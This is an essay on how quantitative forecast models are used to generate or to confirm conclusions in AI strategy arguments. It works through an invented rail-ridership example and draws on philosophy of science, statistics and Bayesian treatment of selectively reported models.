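# Generative and Confirmatory Uses of Quantitative Models in AI Strategy Arguments

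## Generating a conclusion and confirming one

A quantitative forecast model is a set of equations that turns numbers about the present into numbers about the future. Such models are common in arguments about AI strategy, or what governments and AI companies should do as AI systems grow more capable. How fast governments and companies need to act depends on when certain capabilities arrive, and a model can estimate a date or range of dates. Many of these arguments also include a scenario, a written story that follows events month by month. The best-documented AI example is AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published in 2025 with a set of numerical forecasts.

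A story makes a sequence of events concrete enough to picture and criticise, but it needs dates and quantities, and an author who writes "in March 2027" wants a reason for that date, which a model can supply. Some authors run the model first and write the story around its middle estimate. Others write the story from their own judgement, then build a model to test whether its dates are plausible or to persuade readers that they are. Either way, the story and the model are published together, and readers usually can't tell from them which came first.

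### The parts of a forecast model

An invented example without AI makes the parts easy to see. A mayor promises a city a new rail line during an election campaign. The national government pays half the cost of any line that will carry 40,000 weekday trips twenty years from now, so the city's transport agency has to forecast ridership.

The agency starts from *inputs*, which are measured facts: 150,000 people live along the route today, and 120,000 lived there five years ago. To project the future population, it also needs a *functional form*, the shape of the equation. Adding 6,000 people every year gives a straight line and a population of 270,000 after twenty years. Growing by the same percentage every year (25% per five years) gives an exponential curve and 366,000. A third curve, which flattens as the land fills up at 220,000 residents, gives about 210,000. All three pass exactly through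 both measurements, so the measurements give no reason to prefer one.

Then come the *parameters*, the numbers that scale the equation. Say each resident makes three trips a day and 4% of those trips go by rail. With exponential growth,

trips by rail = 366,000 × 3 × 0.04 ≈ 43,900

and the line qualifies.

Nobody knows the rail share in advance, so the agency can use a *simulation with random draws*. A computer picks a share at random from a range, say 2% to 6% with every value equally likely, works out the trips, and repeats this thousands of times. This gives a spread of results instead of one number. About 59% of the runs reach 40,000 trips if growth is exponential, and about 27% do if it follows a straight line. The random draws account only for uncertainty about the rail share, so a reader who sees only "59%" can't tell that a different growth curve would have more than halved it.

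One complete set of such choices is a *specification*. Three curves and three fixed rail shares already make nine of them:

| Population curve | 3% by rail | 4% by rail | 5% by rail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattening | 18,900 | 25,200 | 31,600 |
| Straight line | 24,300 | 32,400 | 40,500 |
| Exponential | 33,000 | 43,900 | 54,900 |

Three of the nine cells qualify. An analyst could defend the choices behind any cell, and methodologists call this room to choose *researcher degrees of freedom*. Allowing two plausible trip rates and two plausible definitions of "along the route" would raise the number of cells to 36. Filling in such a table to see how much the output changes with the choices is called a *sensitivity analysis*.

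### The counterfactual test

Suppose the agency's first run had used the flattening curve and come out at 25,200. The agency might have told the mayor that the line did not qualify, and the mayor might have dropped it. That use of the model is *generative*, because a different output would have produced a different conclusion. Alternatively, the agency might have revised its assumptions until the total passed 40,000, or the mayor might have built the line with city money anyway. That use is *confirmatory*, because the model supports a conclusion that somebody already held. If the first run gives 43,900, the published report is the same in both cases, so telling the two uses apart depends on what would have happened under another output.

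The closest precedent is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* (2007), which is about reasoning in general. One of two boxes contains a diamond, and imperfect signs hint at which. The boxes' owners bid for the services of a clever arguer, and box B's owner bids more. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the page with signs that favour box B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first and writes a probability last. The inquirer's last line is evidence about the diamond, because "in worlds with different portents, a different probability is written at the bottom", whereas the arguer's is evidence about which owner bid more.

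With models, the test applies to one claim at a time. The mayor may be set on building the line whatever the model's output and still use the forecast to decide how long the platforms should be. The model is then confirmatory for the first decision and generative for the second. Likewise, an AI forecaster could be firmly convinced that powerful systems are coming soon and use a model to choose the year in which the story takes place.

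The answer can also be a matter of degree. A mayor who would disregard a forecast of 35,000 might give up at 5,000. Asking how far the output would have had to fall to change the conclusion is therefore more informative than asking for a yes or no.

The main difficulty is that readers see one output and have to guess about the others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion first, and noted that newspapers and academic journals provide little of it. Another suggested checking the author's past accuracy, whether the author had an incentive for bias, and whether the evidence was selected one-sidedly, using spot checks. Models sometimes come with better evidence, such as dated drafts, earlier forecasts by the same people, and discarded versions.

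### From model first to justification afterwards

At one end, the agency forecasts ridership before anyone has promised a line, and that promise depends on the forecast. Even then, prior views can influence the result. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, described how analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, and elsewhere checked combat models that no one could test against a real war. They considered whether the output was reasonable, and if they could not construct a plausible explanation for it, they changed the model. Hodges compared this, a little facetiously, with paying his 15-year-old nephew to write numbers into blank briefing charts and throwing away every set that nobody could explain. The comparison is unfair to modellers who also check against historical casualty rates, as Hodges says the best of them did. But it shows how a model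 can be run before anyone states a conclusion and still have little chance of changing anyone's mind, if people keep rerunning it until its output matches what they already believe.

Further along, authors revise a model and a story together. A draft scenario puts some event in 2030, the model puts it in 2034, and after revisions to both, the published versions agree on 2032. Another comment under Yudkowsky's essay describes a conclusion "pencilled in" at 65, where an unbiased analysis would give 45. Revision might move it to 55, which is still wrong but closer. The commenter thought that repeated rounds could remove nearly all of the original bias, sometimes over many years. That depends on whether the story changes as well as the model. If the authors adjust the model's parameters every time and never the story's dates, more rounds will not help.

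A *sanity check* tests whether a conclusion someone already holds is plausible. After the promise, the agency multiplies a few round numbers on paper, and if it gets 5,000 trips, it goes back to the mayor. Such a check could in principle overturn the conclusion, though in practice it mostly catches large errors. The calculation is a check only if some possible result would have counted as failure.

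In the most extreme confirmatory use, the decision has already been made and the model exists to meet a funding requirement. Hodges reports that a RAND programme manager argued that some decisions need a specific number, such as the ratio of American to Soviet cuts in an arms treaty. If nobody would accept the number without a model's backing, the manager saw no harm in using a model to produce it, provided the analysts were themselves satisfied with the number. Hodges replied that illustration then becomes obfuscation, because it hides where the number came from. His RAND colleague Bankes (1992) wrote in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* that in the worst cases models provide "scientific costume for points of view that are self-serving".

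A *post-hoc model*, one built or finished after the conclusion it supports, is not always confirmatory. If the agency builds its model a year after the promise, but the city treasurer will refuse the money if the forecast is below 40,000 trips, the result can still stop the line. A model built before the promise can also be confirmatory. A mayor who already wants the line might pick a ten-year-old forecast out of several because its total is high. That forecast is older than the promise but had no chance of changing it.

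*Against the Bottom Line*, a reply to Yudkowsky, defends late construction on similar grounds. People usually reach a conclusion by an intuitive process they cannot inspect, look for reasoning that supports it, then check that reasoning and discard what fails. Writing the conclusion first does no harm if the checking is real. Bias enters when people stop checking too early because an argument favours them, or when they replace broken arguments for their own side but not for the alternatives. A modeller who favours the exponential curve, for example, might test it once but keep testing the flattening curve until they find evidence against it.

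### What statisticians mean by "confirmatory"

Statisticians also use the word "confirmatory", but to mean nearly the opposite. Their usage goes back to the American statistician John Tukey. According to *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022), Tukey argued for data analysis as a science of its own in 1962, wrote a course text on exploratory data analysis for his Princeton students in 1968, and published the book *Exploratory Data Analysis* in 1977. The book's first chapter opens by calling exploratory data analysis "detective work". SAS's *Exploratory and Confirmatory Data Analysis*, a page of software documentation, compares confirmatory analysis to a court trial, which weighs the evidence that the detective gathered. Tukey wanted both kinds of analysis. In the abstract of *We need both exploratory and confirmatory* (Tukey, 1980), he observed that ideas come from earlier exploration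 more often than "from lightning strokes", and that important questions can demand the most careful planning for a confirmatory analysis.

Psychologists later made advance planning the defining feature of confirmatory research. Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2012), in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, noted that researchers in their field almost never committed to a method of analysis before seeing the data, and so could tune the method until it gave the result they wanted. They proposed that researchers register their analyses in advance and that only those analyses "deserve the label 'confirmatory'". Wagenmakers, Dutilh and Sarafoglou (2018), in *The Creativity-Verification Cycle in Psychological Science*, trace the rule to the nineteenth-century philosopher C. S. Peirce, who required an investigator to put the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that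 would test it.

In a statistician's confirmatory study, the researcher gives up the freedom to adjust the analysis, which allows the data to go against the hypothesis. Such a study passes the counterfactual test, but the confirmatory use of a forecast model fails it, so "pre-specified test" is a safer name for the statistician's procedure. "Generative" can also mislead, because methodologists say that exploratory work *generates* hypotheses, which leaves open whether the hypotheses are any good.

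Even statisticians dispute the line between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Feest and Devezer (2025), in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, argue that Tukey used "exploration" to mean a thorough examination of the data, mostly without significance tests, whereas psychologists use it for almost any after-the-fact analysis that is labeled exploratory. Gelman (2025), in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*, argues that both compare data with what a model would predict, but that exploration tends to use graphs and an unstated model. A long-range forecast fits neither category well, because no outcome data exist to explore or test when it is published.

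### Uses that do not depend on prediction

A model can also be useful without its output being a believable forecast. Bankes, writing for the US Army, observed that some very large computer models, such as digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions, work superbly. Experiments can check the predictions of these models. A combat model can't be tested this way because nobody can stage a world war several times, and Bankes thought that most systems of interest to policymakers are hard to predict for this or similar reasons. Adding detail to a model of such a system makes it look more realistic but leaves it just as untested.

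Bankes's 1993 article, *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguishes two uses of models. One consolidates knowledge about a system into a model that people use to predict its behaviour. The other, exploratory modelling, runs computational experiments to help people reason where uncertainty is large. Each run shows only what follows if certain assumptions hold. In the earlier report, Bankes wrote that sensitivity analysis is the main result of exploration rather than a side task.

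The rail agency would be working this way if it published all nine cells and concluded that the line qualifies only with exponential growth and a rail share of at least 4%, or with steady growth and a share of 5%. That conclusion depends on the model's output, so the use is generative, even though the agency has forecast nothing. A single run can also be enough to refute a claim that something could not happen, if it happens in a plausible model. The weak point is the choice of runs. Bankes's later *Validation of exploratory modeling* says that the research strategy needs validating, including which models the analyst decided to sample and the logic that connects the runs to the conclusion. If the agency left the flattening curve out of its table, it would mislead the mayor even if its exploration was honest.

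Hodges listed six legitimate uses for unvalidated models, and two of them openly support a conclusion the user already holds. The first is the *a fortiori* argument ("all the more so"). If the government had asked for only 15,000 trips, the agency could have taken the least favourable cell in the table, 18,900, and argued that a line that qualifies on those assumptions qualifies on any realistic ones. The argument is sound if reality differs from the model in the favourable direction, which someone has to show with evidence from outside the model. The second is selling an idea that the model illustrates, as an architect's scale model does. Hodges allowed this as long as the seller attaches the right warning (for the architect, "do not attempt to live in it") and believes the benefits are real.

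*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008) gives sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model, the first of which is explanation. Plate tectonics, for example, explains earthquakes but does not predict when or where the next one will occur. Other reasons include guiding data collection, bracketing outcomes within plausible ranges and disciplining policy debate. Epstein calls his own method, which grows large-scale patterns out of simulated individuals, "generative explanation", a third sense of "generative".

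The reason for modeling that matters most for post-hoc models is that it exposes assumptions to criticism. Epstein argues that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is already running a model, but an implicit one, with hidden assumptions whose consistency nobody has tested. Writing the model down lets other people replicate the result, change an assumption and see what happens, whether the author built it before or after reaching the conclusion. A critic of the rail line can find the exponential curve in the agency's equation and object to it, which is much harder to do with a mayor's hunch.

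The size of this benefit depends on the model. Bankes complained that large models are so opaque that outside experts must trust a "priesthood" of insiders who know the code, and that peer review of them is rare. Epstein's argument also applies only to what the author wrote down. A critic can recover every assumption behind 43,900 from the published equation, but can't learn from it that the agency tried six other specifications that fell short.

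## Does it matter whether the model came first?

Suppose two rail agencies publish the same equation with the same inputs, and both get 43,900 trips, but one ran its model before the mayor's promise and the other ran it afterwards. Philosophers of science have argued for centuries about a similar case involving theories instead of forecasts. A scientist who builds a theory to fit known facts *accommodates* those facts. The theory *predicts* any facts it fits that the scientist did not use in building it. Predictivists hold that predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher lists Leibniz, Peirce and Popper among those who accepted this view, and John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who rejected it.

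### Judging a theory by its content alone

Mill's side of the dispute holds that a theory's support depends only on what the theory states and what the evidence is. On this view, marking a theory down because of how somebody came up with it is a *genetic fallacy*, which means judging a claim by its origin. Mill was arguing with William Whewell, who thought a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Mill answered that such successes were well suited to impressing "the ignorant vulgar".

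Keynes explained why predictions seem to count for more than hypotheses fitted to data afterward. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason adds to the support from the data. A lucky guess has no such reason behind it, so coming first adds no support.

The same reasoning defends a model built after its conclusion. The agency's equation gives 43,900 trips regardless of who does the calculation or what they hope to find. The philosopher Jarrett Leplin wrote that a theorist's "hopes, expectations, knowledge, intentions, or whatever" do not seem to bear on the standing of the theory. Showing that the model was built late does not strengthen an objection to its exponential curve.

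### Less credit for fitting known facts

Karl Popper complained that followers of Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis could adjust those theories after the fact to explain anything that happened. He wanted theories to risk refutation, and held that only successful risky predictions should count as confirmations.

Dates alone are a poor test of whether a fact supports a theory. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way that Newton's theory does not readily explain, and general relativity gave the right drift. Einstein apparently did not use the drift to build the theory, so it would be strange to deny the theory credit because the measurements were old. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore asked whether the theorist built the theory to fit the fact. If not, the fact is *use-novel* for that theory.

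In later work, Worrall asks which part of a theory a fact supports. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of a sodium lamp's yellow light. Physicists can calculate it by shining the lamp through two slits and measuring the bright and dark fringes. The fringes support the version of the theory that includes this wavelength, but only for someone who already has reason to think light is a wave. The bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow is stronger evidence, because it follows from the idea that light is a wave, with no need to fill in a measured value.

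The rail agency's two population counts resemble the fringes. They determine the growth rate of an exponential curve but don't support choosing that curve over the other two.

Ronald Giere went further, arguing that facts a scientist used in building a theory cannot support it at all, because they "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis". Colin Howson's counterexample is an urn of black and white tickets. If you draw 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 300 are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black comes straight from the draws, yet they support it very well. But the urn example involves estimating only one number, by a method that nobody disputes, while the agency also had to choose the curve.

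### The problem of old evidence

Bayesian probability theory looked at first as if it implied Giere's conclusion. On the Bayesian account, evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h* if learning *e* raises the probability of *h*:

P(h | e) > P(h), where P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e)

In 1980, Clark Glymour pointed out a problem with using Bayes' theorem to measure how evidence *e* supports a hypothesis *h*. If everyone already knows *e*, its probability is 1 with or without *h*, so the formula reduces to P(h | e) = P(h). Known facts could then never support any theory, and Mercury's orbit, for example, would not support general relativity.

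Howson's proposed solution was to use the probabilities that someone would have assigned without knowing *e*. This takes some care, as Steele and Werndl (2013) show in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*. In their example, a detective finds an expensive earring and some hair at a murder scene and announces that a rich lady is the most likely killer. It makes sense to ask how much the earring raised the suspicion, but a detective who then cites it as a further reason to suspect her has counted it twice. Steele and Werndl admit that nobody has a settled method for constructing the imagined probabilities.

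### Accommodation and overfitting

The most widely held views today lie between Giere's and Keynes's. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) groups them as *weak predictivism*, the view that prediction is a symptom of some other good feature of a theory. *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober 2004) gives the version that matters most for models. Measurements contain errors, so a good theory should miss most measurements slightly. A curve that passes through every data point is *overfitting*, meaning that it fits the errors too, and the next measurements will have different errors.

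Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data, Penny and Annie. Penny proposes a theory after seeing part of the data, then accurately predicts the rest. Annie proposes a theory that fits all the data after seeing all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, because an overfitted theory would probably have missed the later points, whereas Annie's theory could fit well because she overfit.

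A formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike estimates the risk directly:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

*k* is the number of adjustable parameters, and *L* is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version. Lower scores are better. Each extra parameter adds 2 points, so it has to raise ln L by more than 1 to lower the score.

Suppose an existing rail line carried 20,000, 23,000, 24,000, 27,000 and 31,000 daily trips in five successive years, and the counts have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 1,000.

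| Curve | k | ln L | AIC | Daily trips ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 2 | −5.79 | 15.6 | 56,200 |
| Curve with one bend | 3 | −5.22 | 16.4 | 96,800 |
| Curve through every point | 5 | −4.59 | 19.2 | −3,669,000 |

The bend improves the fit, but ln L rises by only 0.57 and the score gets worse. The curve through every point fits perfectly, has the worst score, and forecasts millions of negative trips. The first two curves' scores differ by less than a point, but their forecasts differ by about 40,000 trips. AI forecasters face the same difficulty when curves fit the same measurements of AI systems but then diverge.

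Hitchcock and Sober think it makes no further difference who predicted and who accommodated once a reader can compute these scores, or if Penny and Annie proposed the same theory. It does matter when the reader doesn't know which theories they proposed or how they arrived at them.

Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, doubt that the formula can replace prediction so completely. Before counting parameters, an analyst has to decide which numbers are adjustable, and there is no formal rule for that. In the rail example, an analyst could fix the amount of bend at its best-fitting value and present it as a known feature of growing cities. The curve would then have two adjustable parameters, and its score would drop to 14.4, which beats the straight line. The published table would look sound unless the reader knew that the analyst took the "known feature" from these same five counts.

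An exact fit is also a weaker sign of bad forecasts than it once seemed. Some models that fit noisy data exactly still do well on new data, and *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses the distinction machine-learning researchers draw between this benign overfitting and the catastrophic kind. A forecaster with five data points has little reason to expect the benign kind.

### What a correct prediction says about the method

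Maher's argument for predictivism starts with a coin-flipping example. One person watches 99 flips, recites the results, and predicts that the next flip will be heads. Another writes down 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Almost everyone would trust the second person more about flip 100. Reciting flips already seen is no evidence of a reliable method, but the chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so it's far more likely that the second person has such a method, however strange that would be.

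Marc Lange changed one detail of the example, making the 99 flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Both people then forecast tails for the next flip, and we trust them about equally. Anyone who looks at the flips can see the pattern, so having predicted them successfully gives us no further reason to trust the predictor.

Roger White (2003) turned the idea into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains by comparing the theorist to an archer. A theorist may have chosen a theory that fits the data because they designed it to fit, or because their way of choosing theories is reliably aimed at the truth. The fit is evidence of reliable aim if we can rule out design, but not if we know the theory was designed to fit.

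White thinks some of this advantage remains even for a reader who has all the scientists' evidence. Good aim depends on accurate instruments and on the principles people use to weigh evidence, and even experts can't be sure how reliable these are. Each success gives them a little more reason for confidence.

In both arguments, the credit comes from correct predictions. A ridership forecast for twenty years from now can't be checked yet, so an agency that ran its model before the promise has avoided one way of going wrong but hasn't earned the archer's advantage. It could begin to earn that advantage by accurately forecasting next year's trips on its existing lines.

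### Tuned climate models

Climate scientists face this question when they *tune*, or calibrate, a model by adjusting uncertain inputs until its output matches past observations. A standard example of such an input is the cooling effect of aerosols, small airborne particles that come partly from industry. Many climate scientists hold that data used for tuning cannot also be evidence for the model. An authoritative chapter quoted by Steele and Werndl states that agreement with such data "cannot be used to build confidence in that model".

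Steele and Werndl disagree. Their toy example compares the hypothesis that some quantity follows a straight line with the hypothesis that it follows a quadratic curve. Each hypothesis has two parameters that can take the values 1 to 4, which makes 16 versions apiece. Using the data to find the best versions of the line is tuning. The same data also help decide between line and curve, because the probability of the data under "straight line" is an average over all 16 versions, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. The line gains support if its versions fit better on average, or if the versions that fit were the more plausible ones to begin with. Finding one far-fetched version that fits is therefore not enough to favour a hypothesis.

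They find the same double use in published work. Harvey and Kaufmann (2002) compared models of the past two and a half centuries of warming, some with only human influences and some with natural ones too. All the best-performing models included natural influences. Harvey and Kaufmann also used the same temperature records to halve the plausible range for the aerosol effect.

In *Model Tuning and Predictivism*, a talk that preceded a 2015 paper, Frisch (2014) rejected both the climate scientists' rule and the view that tuning is simply hypothesis testing. Frisch defended weak predictivism, the view that successful predictions sometimes confirm a model more than data it was adjusted to fit, and considered climate tuning one of those cases. In another 2014 talk, *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, Frisch called tuning unavoidable. Steele and Werndl's later paper, *Model-Selection Theory*,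 calls common intuitions about use-novel data "too crude".

Steele and Werndl seem right about the logic, but Frisch's view is probably the better guide for an outsider. Nobody can average over the possible versions of a full climate model the way a reader can average over 16 versions of a line, because the model's developers made many choices. The model's history is therefore still informative.

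### Fitting a model to a belief

All of these arguments assume that there are data to fit. Annie had to match measurements that somebody else could repeat, but a modeller who raises the rail share until the total passes 40,000 is fitting the model to the mayor's promise. AIC can't detect this, because *L* is the probability of observed outcomes and there are none.

Climate science has a mild version of the problem. RealClimate (2016), a blog by climate scientists, describes how the developers of a Hamburg model tuned it to avoid 7°C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles. According to the post, this was probably justified because plenty of evidence rules out such a high value, but tuning to a specific value inside the usual range of 2 to 4.5°C would not be. A rail agency could likewise reject a specification in which every resident takes forty trains a day, but it has no such grounds for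 preferring 43,900 trips to 32,400.

When the target is only a belief, the model's agreement with it is not evidence, because the modeller would have got that agreement whatever the truth was. Using measured inputs doesn't change this. Steele and Werndl show that if rival models agree about the past and differ only about the future, as the three population curves do, past data have the same probability under each and cannot favour any of them. Reality might also follow a fourth curve that nobody has written down, and we cannot say how probable the data would be under it.

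A reader could also repeat the detective's mistake and count the same evidence twice. The mayor probably expected heavy ridership because the city was growing, and the model takes that same growth as its input. If the growth favours heavy ridership over light by three to one, a reader who treats the mayor's confidence and the model as separate evidence will arrive at odds of nine to one.

A model fitted to a belief can still be informative if the reader uses it to work out what the belief requires. For ridership to reach 40,000 trips, rail's share must be about 3.6% under exponential growth, 4.9% under straight-line growth, and 6.3% under the flattening curve. A reader can compare these shares with those of similar cities. This turns a hunch about ridership into a checkable claim, so it doesn't matter that the hunch came first.

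### Is timing only a clue?

If timing matters only as a clue to choices that the reader can't see, it should stop mattering once the reader sees them all. If the agency published a log of every specification it ran, with its reasons, readers would learn that three of the nine cells qualify, and the date of the promise would tell them little more. The urn and the alternating coin don't need a log because they involve no choices that could be hidden.

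Publication dates can also mislead. Douglas and Magnus describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly predicts that the evidence will turn up. The prediction is published before the evidence, but the theory has only the support of an accommodation. Eric Barnes proposes looking at someone's grounds for endorsing a theory, regardless of how they built it. His proposal comes close to the counterfactual test, because both concern what the author's confidence depended on.

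A log of modelling choices is hard to complete, because modellers drop some options without running them when they can guess the result. Peter Lipton also argued that people who adjust a theory to fit a fact are poor judges of whether the adjustment is natural, so the reasons in the log may look better to the author than they should. Even when an author is entirely open, then, knowing whether the model came first still gives readers a clue to choices the author didn't notice. How much less weight to give a model that came after the conclusion depends on how many ways there were to reach the wanted answer, which calls for a probability calculation.

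Dellsén adds a reason to favour accommodation. Nobody can fake data to suit a hypothesis that does not exist yet, so a theory built on older data is less vulnerable to fraud than one whose author sought the data afterwards. In the rail case, this is a reason to trust a census from before the election over a household survey that the mayor's office commissioned after it.

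## How far a selected model should move a reader

Before seeing any model, the city treasurer thinks there is a 30% chance that the rail line will carry 40,000 trips a day in twenty years. The agency then runs one model, having promised to publish the result whatever it is, and the model forecasts more than 40,000. How far this should move the treasurer depends on how often such models are right. Suppose such a model forecasts more than 40,000 trips with probability 0.8 if the line will reach that number, and with probability 0.2 if it won't. The forecast is then four times as probable if the line will reach 40,000 trips as if it won't. This number, 4, is called the *likelihood ratio*.

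Bayes' theorem is simplest in odds form, where the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. For example, a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7, and a likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 12 to 7, or about 63%.

### Picking the model that passes

Now suppose the agency wants the line, tries *k* specifications, and publishes one that passes. The report on the treasurer's desk looks exactly the same as before, but the treasurer should now ask how probable it was that at least one specification would pass. If the specifications are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability 0.2^k if the claim is true and 0.8^k if it is false, so

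likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.2^k) / (1 − 0.8^k)

| Specifications tried | Chance of a pass if true | Chance of a pass if false | Likelihood ratio | Treasurer's new probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 2.67 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 2.03 | 47% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.49 | 39% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 32% |

An agency with a true claim would probably have passed on the first attempt, so trying more specifications helps it little. An agency with a false claim has a two in three chance of passing if it tries five specifications, and a nine in ten chance if it tries ten. However many it tries, a pass is still more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so a pass never counts against the claim. But a move from 30% to 32% is smaller than most people's uncertainty about whether to start at 25% or 35%.

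*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) uses a coin to explain why readers have to account for how an author chose what to report. The coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. If the speaker chose those three flips before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and leaves out every tail, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The essay makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens an empty room and lets the contestant switch rooms. Whether the contestant should switch depends on the host's rule for choosing which room to open, even though the contestant sees the same empty room under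 every rule.

The calculation also qualifies *The Bottom Line*, which treats a hired arguer's written conclusion as evidence only of who paid more, though it allows that owners with a better case might be more likely to hire an arguer. The conclusion may be worthless as evidence, but the arguer's success in finding support for it is some evidence if an arguer with a false claim would sometimes have failed. With ten specifications to try, an arguer with a false claim fails 11% of the time.

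Both essays warn against using the filter as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. In the rail case, the discount applies to the fact that a model passed the filter, but not to the model's census counts, which the treasurer can check and which selection didn't make any less reliable.

### When the reader doesn't know how hard the author searched

Readers seldom know *k*. Suppose the treasurer thinks it equally likely that the agency ran one model or searched through ten. Averaged over the two cases, the chance of a pass is 0.9 if the claim is true and about 0.546 if it is false. The ratio is 1.65, which raises the treasurer's probability that the claim is true to 41%.

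That is well below 2.56, the midpoint between 4 and 1.12, because the pass is also evidence about whether the agency searched. An agency that searches nearly always gets a pass, while an agency that runs one model usually doesn't. After seeing the pass, the treasurer should raise the probability that the agency searched from 50% to about 71%. A reader who sees even a 10% chance of a ten-model search should end at 57% instead of 63%.

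### Bad news from an author who wanted good news

The same agency might report that it tried to get the line past 40,000 and couldn't. If it tried five independent specifications and all of them failed, that result is 1,024 times as probable if the claim is false as if it is true, and the treasurer's 30% falls to about 0.04%. That figure is too extreme to believe because it depends on the independence assumption, but the treasurer is right to lower the estimate. If the agency ran only one model, the failure still lowers the estimate to 10%, the same as a neutral analyst's failure would. An unfavorable result from a motivated author is therefore at least as strong as evidence as one from a neutral author, and stronger if the motivated author tried other specifications first.

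The asymmetry arises because the treasurer expects a ten-model search to produce good news about 92% of the time. Since good news is nearly certain, the rare bad news should change the treasurer's view much more. For the same reason, a confirmatory model that its author published even though it contradicted the story deserves more attention than several that agreed.

### How much depends on the assumptions

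The most important assumption is that the five specifications are independent. Specifications built on the same census and travel survey will tend to pass or fail together. Suppose a shared input settles all five results half the time, and the results are independent the rest of the time. The search then gives the agency fewer real chances of a pass, so the ratio for a selected pass rises from 1.49 to about 2.06, and the treasurer's probability for the claim becomes 47%. If all five fail, that probability is 7%, which is more believable than the 0.04% implied by full independence.

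Dependence can also make a pass less informative. If the agency keeps raising the rail share until the total passes, a pass is certain, so the ratio is 1 and the treasurer should stay at 30%.

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are also invented, and nobody has a long enough record of twenty-year forecasts to replace them. If the model passes 60% of the time when the claim is true and 40% when it is false, a single run, with no selection, has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. That puts the treasurer at 39%, the same as a model with the 0.8 and 0.2 rates picked from five. A reader who doubts that anyone can model the subject already gives the result little weight, so selection leaves little more to discount.

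### What publishing the runs changes

If the agency publishes all its runs, there is no selection problem. Each independent pass multiplies the odds by 4, and each failure divides them by 4. Four passes out of five leave the treasurer 96% confident in the claim, three leave him or her 63% confident, and two leave 10%. Three passes out of five, fully reported, give the treasurer as much reason to believe the claim as a single passing model that wasn't picked from several, and much more than if the agency had published only its best run.

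A sensitivity table is weaker evidence when the author chose which variants to show. If the agency runs only three specifications and all three pass, the likelihood ratio is 64. If it tries ten and prints three that pass whenever it can find three, the ratio is about 3.1. A row of agreeing variants can therefore look like strong confirmation but be weaker evidence than a single run that would have been reported whatever its result.

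Readers can also learn from where an author stops. In a comment under the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a listener's probability rises while a clever arguer keeps producing points and drops suddenly at "Therefore...", because the listener then knows there are no more. If an author had time and reason to run dozens of variants but shows only two, the missing ones count against the claim.

Published code lets the reader sample specifications too. Suppose the treasurer puts the probability at 39% after seeing the agency's best of five, then has an assistant run one new specification, chosen before seeing its output. The probability rises to about 72% if it passes and falls to about 14% if it fails. That single run is stronger evidence than the agency's best of five, but someone has to do it. Code that nobody reruns still discourages an author from searching carelessly, though this effect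 is hard to include in the formula.

### Reading silence

An agency can also publish no model. The economist Paul Milgrom analysed this case in 1981, with an interested party, such as a seller, who may withhold facts but may not lie. Suppose the treasurer knows that the agency has run a forecast and that the result is equally likely to be 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 or 50,000 trips. If the treasurer reads silence as the average, 30,000, an agency holding 40,000 or 50,000 will publish. The average of the remaining results is 20,000, so an agency holding 30,000 will publish too. By the same reasoning, so will an agency holding 20,000. Only an agency holding 10,000 stays silent, so the treasurer should read silence as the worst result.

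The argument fails when the audience doesn't know whether there is anything to withhold. If there is only a 50% chance that the agency ran a forecast, it might be silent because it has none, and the treasurer should respond to silence by estimating about 25,700 trips. An agency with a forecast of 10,000 or 20,000 can then safely withhold it, because the treasurer can't distinguish it from an agency that never ran a model. Readers of strategy arguments usually don't know whether a model has been withheld either, since an author has no duty to mention an abandoned spreadsheet.

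### Models proposed after the data are in

In Milgrom's setting, the seller controls which facts the buyer sees. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuasion in which everyone already has the facts and the persuader supplies only an interpretation. After looking at the data, the persuader proposes a model that connects them to the future. The audience compares it with its earlier model and adopts whichever makes the known data more probable.

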